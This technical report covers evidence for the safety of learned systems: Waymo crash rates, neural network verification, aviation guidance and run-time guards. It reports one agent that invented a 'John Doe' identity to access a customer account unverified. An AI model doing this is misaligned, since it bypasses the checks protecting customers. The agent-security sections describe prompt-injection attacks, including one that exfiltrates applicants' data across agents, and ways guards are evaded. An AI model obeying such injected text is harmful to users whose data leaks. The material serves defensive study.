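Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it. But even about nine crashes, the top of a 95% confidence interval, would be 85% fewer than expected. The figures for single cities are less reliable. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

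Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

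The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that companies had to send to the federal regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard in 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than theirs.

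The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Location probably explains most of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and Waymo's is weighted towards the places its taxis go. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, about half the lower benchmark.

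The comparison favours Waymo in several other ways. Nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by a similar amount. The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues warn that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

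Waymo's safety record covers a limited range of conditions, with no freeways and no cities that get appreciable snow. Remote staff can advise a car in confusing situations, so the results describe the whole service, not just the learned components. Waymo also pools results from all its software releases. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

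These limits are reasonable, but two methods with different weaknesses both showed large reductions, which is still good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer common crashes than average drivers on similar streets. The evidence does not extend to other companies, because American regulators require crash reports but not mileage, and only Waymo had published the mileage Teoh and colleagues needed to calculate a crash rate.

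Waymo's crash rates are still well above the threshold for extreme reliability. At an average of 30 miles an hour, its cars have about 2 × 10^-5 injury crashes per hour and about 3 × 10^-7 serious crashes per hour. Better software could prevent only some of these crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Similarly, in the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

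### What the mileage shows about deaths

About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the 3/t rule, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. To show that it is 100 times safer, it would have to drive 25 billion miles without one.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* that demonstrating reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. Such distances seemed out of reach at the time, when Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most autonomous miles any developer had logged was about 1.3 million. Waymo has since driven about 200 times that distance, but much of it was with paying passengers, after the company had already decided that its cars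 were safe enough.

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. Between zero and three of its three crashes in this category could have been fatal, not counting any crashes for which it could not obtain a police report. The next table shows what each possibility would imply.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
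|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

Waymo could claim to match the national figure of 1.2 for human drivers only if it had had no fatal crashes. But that figure includes freeways and country roads. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo would still compare favourably with that rate after one fatal crash, but not after two. The IIHS study found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

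Zipper (2026) also argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even if robotaxis prove safer, there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. His title understates what is known about injuries but is still fair about deaths.

There is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too. If serious crashes are as likely to be fatal with Waymo's cars as with human drivers, a 95% reduction in serious crashes should bring a similar reduction in deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had already had, so they could not reveal a new kind of fatal mistake, such as discarding the record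 of a pedestrian's path each time her label changes.

More driving will help, though slowly for the strongest claims. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. Supporting an extreme claim of at most 10^-7 deaths per hour would require about 900 million miles without a death, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. The fleet would need another three years to reach that total at its present pace. Even a fleet ten times safer than the national average would have only about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a death.

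These calculations leave out any prior confidence in the car's design. Strigini would include it, but he accepts in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that strong claims would still be hard to prove.

At its present pace, Waymo would need more than a century to reach 25 billion miles. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would get there in about seven. By then its cars would run different software in many more places, and the early miles would count only if someone could show that neither change had made deaths more likely.

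## Proving properties of a neural network

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it even though nobody wrote its rules. They usually prove that every input in one region produces an output in another region. For a collision-avoidance network, the input region might be every encounter in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and the output region every answer except "carry on". Like the proof of the absolute-value function, such a proof covers all the inputs in its region. It is useful only if someone can describe both regions in numbers.

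### Bounds and splits on a tiny network

Many networks combine weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. This network has two ReLUs and happens to compute the absolute value of x:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Each ReLU gives a result between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both ReLUs reaching 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

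Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is zero or more, the second ReLU gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first ReLU gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1.

Each ReLU in a larger network may be on or off, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n cases to check. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows how to solve it quickly in every case.

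Better bounds can avoid many of the splits. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and relu(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. Modern tools push sloping bounds like these through the whole network, which is called bound propagation, and split only where the result is still too loose. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that bounding methods can give bounds much looser than the true range but finds that they work well in practice.

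### Why ACAS Xu could be specified

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers used a mathematical model of encounters to calculate the best advice in advance, and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks that imitate the table and together take up less than 3 MB.

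The correct behavior of these networks is unusually easy to specify because the table already contains the right answers and each network has only five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. A condition like "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but a pedestrian in a camera image can't be defined by a range of pixel values.

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties with their tool, Reluplex, which either proves a property or finds an input that violates it.

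| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
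| Six properties of single networks | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 violated, 1 out of time |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the property. The single violation in the last row was a real error, in which a network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

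Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all had succeeded, the 3/n rule would have bounded the failure probability at about 2 × 10^-6 per encounter, but only for the mix of encounters simulated. The proofs cover every input within their regions, but they concern single pieces of advice, and none shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this left its answers without a full guarantee.

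### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

Ten properties specify ACAS Xu only partially, while the table specifies it completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole table. It trains a network on every entry, tests it on every entry, and stores the entries the network gets wrong in a second, smaller table. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest entry and checks the smaller table first. It runs the network only if the entry isn't there. The combination therefore matches the original table at every entry, however poor the network is. Overfitting, normally a fault in machine learning, does no harm because there are no unseen entries.

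They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of mistakes | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The guarantee of 100% agreement applies only at the entries. The turning system has 41 values for the angle to the other aircraft, or one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. Any angle in between gets the advice for the nearest of those values, whereas the original system interpolates. According to Christensen and colleagues, a 2021 study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds and at one moment in the encounter.

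The saving in memory is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with a full ACAS X table, which needs 4 GiB or more but has far more entries. Storing the simplified systems' advice as plain lists, with one byte per entry, would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents. These lists would be smaller than the Safety Nets and give the same guarantee. The researchers expect tighter packing to shrink the larger system to about 20 MiB, and they warn that none of their sizes predicts the size of a production system. Compression would matter much more for a full-scale ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the table, but nobody has yet shown how many mistakes its networks would make.

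A Safety Net gives a learned component an exact guarantee because somebody already has every right answer. No such table exists for camera images.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network gives it a different label. To rule these out, researchers take a picture x that a person has labelled and try to prove that no small change to it changes the network's label. The network is locally robust at x, within a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every picture whose pixel values are all within δ of those in x.

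Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved local robustness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks trained to make such proofs easier and tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. One network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% when each pixel value could change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8 steps. About a third of the test pictures therefore had no guarantee in the first case, and almost two thirds had none in the second.

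### What the tools could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, won in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, with Claude Code in two months.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Properties | Result |
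|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 violated |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | All proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 proved by the winner, 200 reported by another tool |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | None proved, 36 violated |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 proved, 662 violated |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question within the limit of about two minutes per question, including the kinds that Reluplex had failed to settle after hours. VGG-16 was the largest network in the contest, and its properties ranged from changes to a single pixel to tiny changes across the whole picture. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller than VGG-16, but no tool proved any of them robust for even one picture.

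Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The two transformers in the contest have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make proofs easier. They classify about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties for these networks, each allowing a change of one step in 255. This result needs caution because the designers had removed almost every case with a known counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the problems may therefore not expose a faulty tool. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The safer figure is the 123 properties that the contest's winner reported proving.

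Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty, and even α,β-CROWN received one in more than 3,000 answers. These tools are part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean does for software.

Rounding is another weak point, because many tools model the network in exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds at every step. An input very close to the boundary of a property may therefore satisfy it in exact arithmetic but violate it on a real processor. The first proof of the absolute-value function had a similar flaw, since it did not account for the limits of a 32-bit integer.

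### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for these tools. It adds random noise to a picture many times, asks the network to label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no change to the picture smaller than

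R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot swing far.

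Nobody knows p exactly, but sampling gives a lower bound. If n noisy copies all get the same label, engineers can claim that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the chance that the claim is wrong. With a lower p, that many agreeing labels would have had a probability below α. For 100,000 agreeing samples and noise of 0.5, the results are:

| Chance that the certificate is wrong | Lower bound on p | Certified radius R |
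|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 10^-9 | 0.99979 | 1.77 |

Making the certificate a million times less likely to be wrong shrinks the radius by only about 7%. Engineers could instead keep the radius at 1.91 by tripling the number of samples.

This is easy because engineers choose the noise, and a computer can draw as many independent samples from it as they want. Smoothing needs no operational profile, only a good random number generator. It also avoids Levy and Perl's assumption that a network's scores follow a bell curve, because the bell curve here describes noise that the engineers added. However, the 10^-9 is the chance of an unlucky draw of noise, and does not measure how often a car will misread a street.

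Increasing the radius takes many more samples than reducing the chance of error. Doubling it from 1.91, with the same noise, would take about 5 × 10^14 agreeing samples. A radius of 1.77 is also small for a full-sized picture. VGG-16 takes in 150,528 values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of about 0.005 in every value, or a change from 0 to 1 in three of them. A sticker on a road sign would change the picture far more than that. Speed is also an obstacle, because processing ten camera pictures a second would take a million runs of the network every second.

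### Stable answers and correct answers

A robustness certificate guarantees that the network's answer stays the same for every nearby picture, even when that answer is wrong. If a network calls a pedestrian a bicycle, the certificate guarantees that it will call every nearby picture a bicycle too. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by using human-supplied labels, but the pictures a car takes in use have no labels. How often the network will be right about them must be estimated statistically, with all the limits of testing. Two successive pictures of someone crossing a road can also differ by much more than 2 steps in 255, so a certificate for the first may not cover the second.

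Adding a model of the camera is one way to get closer to a proof about perception. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a generator network produces a picture of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools treat the two as a single network and check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input in a small range. The two leading tools each proved 8 of the 21 properties and found violations of 12. Unlike a proof of local robustness, a successful proof shows that the estimated distance is close to the true one. But the generator becomes part of the trusted base, and the proof covers only the pictures it can produce.

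The sentence classifiers show the same problem with text. They sort sentences for purposes such as recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 4,000 parameters takes a list of 30 numbers as input. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing the lists for those rewordings, and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

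No proof of this kind covers the behavior of a large language model. A model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times the size of the transformers in the contest. Faster tools would not be enough, because a proof also requires a defined output region, and nobody has a mathematical description of every honest or harmless reply.

### Aviation guidance for learned components

Aviation regulators are still working out what evidence to accept for learned components. The European regulator, EASA, has published guidance for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or cooperates with them (Level 2). The proposed next issue of the guidance adds Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the software levels A to E.

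The guidance is not yet binding. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a plan to turn it into regulation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In the United States, the FAA has also issued initial guidance, according to Christensen and colleagues. An international working group is preparing an industry standard, AS6983.

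In its guidance, EASA asks developers to quantify how well a network will perform beyond its training data, but acknowledges that the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. A Safety Net meets this request in an unusual way, because its error is zero at every entry in the table.

So far, developers have shown that machine learning can fit within ordinary aviation assurance methods only up to Level C, and only for selected functions such as reading runway signs. Regulators allow the failures associated with Level C to happen about 100 times as often as extreme reliability would permit. Christensen and colleagues report that standard methods are insufficient above Level C and that learned components there will need separate assurance methods. Collision avoidance probably belongs above Level C, since wrong advice could steer one aircraft into another.

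## Guarding a learned component with one that can be assured

When engineers cannot prove enough about a learned component, they can make a simpler component, the guard, responsible for safety. The guard checks each action before it takes effect. If an action would be unsafe, the guard blocks it or hands control to a fallback. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, endorses it.

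### Building a guard for a drone

Suppose a learned component flies a drone, which is safe as long as it stays inside a "geofence", a marked-out block of airspace. The design takes four steps.

1. Choose a property that is simple enough to check. Staying inside the fence depends only on the drone's position and motion.
2. Write a conventional guard that calculates whether the drone could still stop before the fence. At 20 metres a second, a drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres. If the guard checks ten times a second, the drone can travel 2 metres between checks, and its measured position may be wrong by 3 metres. The guard must therefore take over 45 metres from the fence.
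3. Build a safe fallback, such as a conventional autopilot that brakes, hovers and lands.
4. Prove or certify the guard, the fallback and the switch between them. Claim nothing for the learned component.

The safety argument doesn't depend on the learned component, so developers can retrain it every week without redoing the proof. The proof still relies on physical assumptions, and a strong tailwind or a heavier load could make 45 metres too short.

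### Guarding the AI or trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to assure the learned component itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards.

Guarding a learned component makes sense because engineers can inspect and verify a small conventional guard far more fully than the component itself. They already use such guards for bought-in software of unknown quality in critical systems.

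An argument for trusting the learned component is that simple guards are crude. A sophisticated perception system can notice danger earlier than an emergency brake and respond more gently. For many tasks, such as giving medical advice, nobody has found a simple property to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly criticize work on trustworthiness for often misjudging the possible harms and how much confidence is needed that they won't occur.

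Most real designs combine the two. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. Only the shutdown system has to meet the safety target, but the other two make disruptive shutdowns rare. Similarly, a better learned component can reduce how often its guard has to intervene.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more doubtful about guardrails inside a language model. Such a guardrail relies on the model's interpretation of the situation, so one error in that interpretation can make both the model and the guardrail fail. They recommend that developers let outside checks connect to their models.

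For extreme reliability, guarding has the stronger case, but only if the guard can sense what it needs to know without AI.

### What a guard can sense without AI

The drone's guard gets the drone's position from a conventional navigation system, but a car's guard needs to know where the pedestrians are, which usually requires a learned perception system. Conventional code can check that the car's planned path avoids every object the perception system lists. If the list omits a pedestrian, the check will pass and the car may hit her. Bloomfield and Rushby call systems like the drone "assuredly guarded" and systems like the car "unassuredly guarded".

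A car can also have a guard that doesn't use AI, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking, but it protects against only some kinds of crashes. One American study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side-on collisions at intersections.

Designers can add a gentler guard that acts before the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car violently at the last moment. A guard with its own learned perception could treat the object as an obstruction much earlier and change lanes. Nobody can make a strong reliability claim for this middle guard, but it doesn't need one because it is there to make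 emergency braking rare.

Sometimes it is easier to change the task. A driverless shuttle on its own isolated track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians or other vehicles, so a conventional guard may be enough.

### A driverless freight train

A freight train on an ordinary railway is an intermediate case, because it follows a fixed path but people can get onto the track. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) used a thought experiment to examine whether such a train could be certified with no driver or other staff on board.

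The train control design confines AI to the perception system, mainly to detect obstacles. Conventional signalling still assigns each train its route, and fixed rules determine when the train slows down and speeds up again. Existing railway standards can therefore cover almost the whole system. Only obstacle detection needs newer methods, for which the design uses UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

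The obstacle detector has three modules, each with two channels. If the modules disagree, the system falls back to a safe state. Peleska and colleagues calculated a hazard rate below 10^-7 per hour for this design, even with cameras as the only sensors. At that rate, a system with learned perception would reach the threshold for extreme reliability.

The calculation assumes that the modules make mistakes independently, an assumption that did not hold for separately written programs. If fog hides one obstacle in 100,000 from all three modules, the joint failure probability is at least 10^-5, however rarely each module fails for other reasons.

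The result also applies only up to 120 km/h, because Peleska and colleagues found no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. They considered it infeasible to make a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains.

### A guard that may be perfect

Engineers cannot normally multiply the failure probabilities of two components to get the probability that both fail, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found an exception for a guard so simple that it may be "perfect", in the sense that Rushby applied to aircraft software.

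Let p be the probability that the main system fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the guard has any flaw at all. Assume the worst about a flawed guard: that it fails every time the main system does. The whole system can then fail only if the main system fails on this demand and the guard is flawed. The guard is either flawed or not, and this is the same on every demand. Learning that it is flawed therefore reveals nothing about whether this particular demand will defeat the main system, so the two probabilities can be multiplied:

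chance of system failure ≤ p × q.

If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the guard is flawed, the bound is 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6. The worst-case assumption already allows for any tendency of the two to fail together.

The idea came from Sizewell B, whose main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code and whose hard-wired backup is far simpler. It depends on several conditions:

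- Either component can bring the system to a safe state alone, and the two share almost no machinery.
- The guard is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible.
- The estimate of q allows for mistakes in the guard's specification, because a guard that is proved correct may still not be perfect.
- Any fault common to both components adds its own probability to the bound. Littlewood and Rushby suggest allowing 10^-5 for this, which would raise the bound in the example from 10^-6 to 1.1 × 10^-5.

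The drone's design procedure did not rely on the learned component being reliable. In this formula, that means setting p to 1, which leaves a bound of q, or one in 1,000. To get the other factor of 1,000, engineers have to test the learned component. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 demands without a failure would support a p of 10^-3 with 95% confidence. That much testing is practical, but they may have to repeat it whenever they retrain the component.

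If an attacker can repeat a failing input, p is 1 again, so testing cannot provide that factor. The whole claim must then rest on the guard.

### Checking what an AI agent produces

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Its outputs are often easier to guard than a car's because they are already digital. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a well-assured conventional tool can check a plan, a schedule or code, it doesn't matter how an AI system produced it. The clearest example is Lean checking an AI-written proof.

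A spending limit is another such guard. Suppose an agent may spend up to $500 a day. A few lines of ordinary code add up the day's payments and reject any that would take the total above $500. If the agent has no other way to pay, the owner cannot lose more than $500 a day through it, even if an attacker takes complete control of the model. The limit has to apply to the total, because a limit of $500 per payment would allow a hundred payments of $499.

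Some outputs have no reliable checker. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples are strategies for real-world situations and designs too original for the simulator to handle, such as an aeroplane whose two sides differ.

### CaMeL: restricting what untrusted text can do

An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter a hidden instruction in them, such as "forward this file to the following address", which security researchers call an indirect prompt injection. Training can make a model less likely to obey these instructions, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what these instructions can affect.

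Suppose that a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and a conventional program:

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the database. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. The reading model summarises the records. It has no access to tools, so it cannot send anything.
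3. A conventional interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who have no permission to read it.

A hidden instruction in the database could spoil the summary but could not add another recipient. The guarantee, as described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that untrusted data can influence which of the planned steps the agent takes but cannot add new ones.

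This protection makes the agent less useful. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of tasks in the original evaluation. Security policies can reduce the rate further. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 7 of 21 messaging tasks with policies switched on, and a similar system completed 8 with policies on, down from 15 without them.

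CaMeL may reduce task success less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced success on a set of multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

A lack of successful attacks is, by itself, weak evidence of security. By the 3/n rule, 629 failed attacks show only that fewer than about 0.5% of similar attacks would succeed. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They warn that this does not show general robustness, because attackers who adapted their methods beat every leading model in a large-scale test. *The Same Zero* (2026) states in its full title that identical attack success rates can imply different guarantees. CaMeL's lack of successful attacks is more convincing because its design explains why the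 attacks fail.

The guarantee does not automatically carry over to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied CaMeL separately to a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent. The coordinator included the summary, which contained a hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

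The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In a larger test, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with the separate channels.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, point out that a phishing message could trick a user into giving the agent a malicious request. They also note CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a large organisation would have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools. Information can leak indirectly too. If a program reads a secret number and sends that many web requests, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

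Tallam and Miller wrote that the evidence for CaMeL's safeguards came from benchmark results, and they recommended using a proof assistant to prove properties of its interpreter and policy engine. CaMeL has the right structure for a strong guarantee, but without such a proof it has not completed the final step of the design procedure.

### Why blocking unsafe steps is not enough

A guard can block most unsafe actions and still leave an agent unable to finish its work safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies of agent safety, highlights a result in which the guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings.

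The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The experiment doesn't show that blocking caused the low success rate, because even without a guard the agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks safely and correctly. The agents used two small open models, and each guard was the same model as its agent, with different instructions. In the rare cases where a guard rejected three proposals in a row, the system accepted the last one. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest rating for certainty.

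In one run without a guard, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted this, so the agent got into an account without verifying the customer. One of the models invented identifiers like these in about 94% of the shop conversations. Sah and colleagues propose a conventional check that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain from an earlier lookup. Such a check needs a trustworthy record of where data came from, which *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on an agent's history.

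A guard that catches 94% of unsafe actions is also far too weak for a long task. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the guard's misses are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. This calculation is only a rough guide, because blocking an action changes what the agent tries next, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) points out.

The daily spending limit avoids this problem because it is an invariant. Every payment the guard allows keeps the total within $500, so the guarantee holds for a task of any length.

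To finish a task safely, a system must be able to recover from a block. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a system that tries to do so by reconstructing a safe action. It safely completed 1,607 of 2,240 tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. Blocking alone could be just as secure, but it safely completed substantially fewer tasks.

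### Signs that a guard will fail

Frequent false alarms are the easiest warning sign to measure. If a car's guard checks for danger ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it would brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Operators may respond to false alarms by weakening the guard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking. Littlewood and Rushby add that an unnecessary intervention can itself cause harm, so a safety case should limit unnecessary interventions as well as missed dangers.

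False alarms are also why an attack rate alone is a poor way to compare guards for agents. The table below uses AgentDojo results from *The Same Zero* and from *CT0* (2026), which tested two guards called S1 and S2. The experiments used different models and tasks, so the useful comparisons are within each row.

| Guard | Successful attacks, without and with the guard | User tasks completed, without and with the guard |
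|---|---|---|
| Rule-based gate, *The Same Zero* | 4.3%, 0.5% | 86.6%, 79.7% |
| S1, *CT0* | 16 of 64, 4 of 64 | 23 of 32, 13 of 32 |
| S2, *CT0* | 16 of 64, 2 of 64 | 23 of 32, 22 of 32 |

S2 stopped more attacks than S1 and cost only one task instead of ten, so a large loss of usefulness is not inevitable.

A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. If the guard stops an agent halfway through changing a customer's flight, the agent may have cancelled the old booking without making the new one. The designer can avoid this by having the agent reserve the new flight first. Stopping can be a poor fallback for vehicles too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of reports of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco.

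The hardest problem to notice is that the guaranteed property may not cover all of the harm it is meant to prevent. A drone can stay inside its geofence and still hit someone. The three attacks that got past the gate in *The Same Zero* all changed a password, an action the gate's rules did not adequately cover. The gate also checked a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

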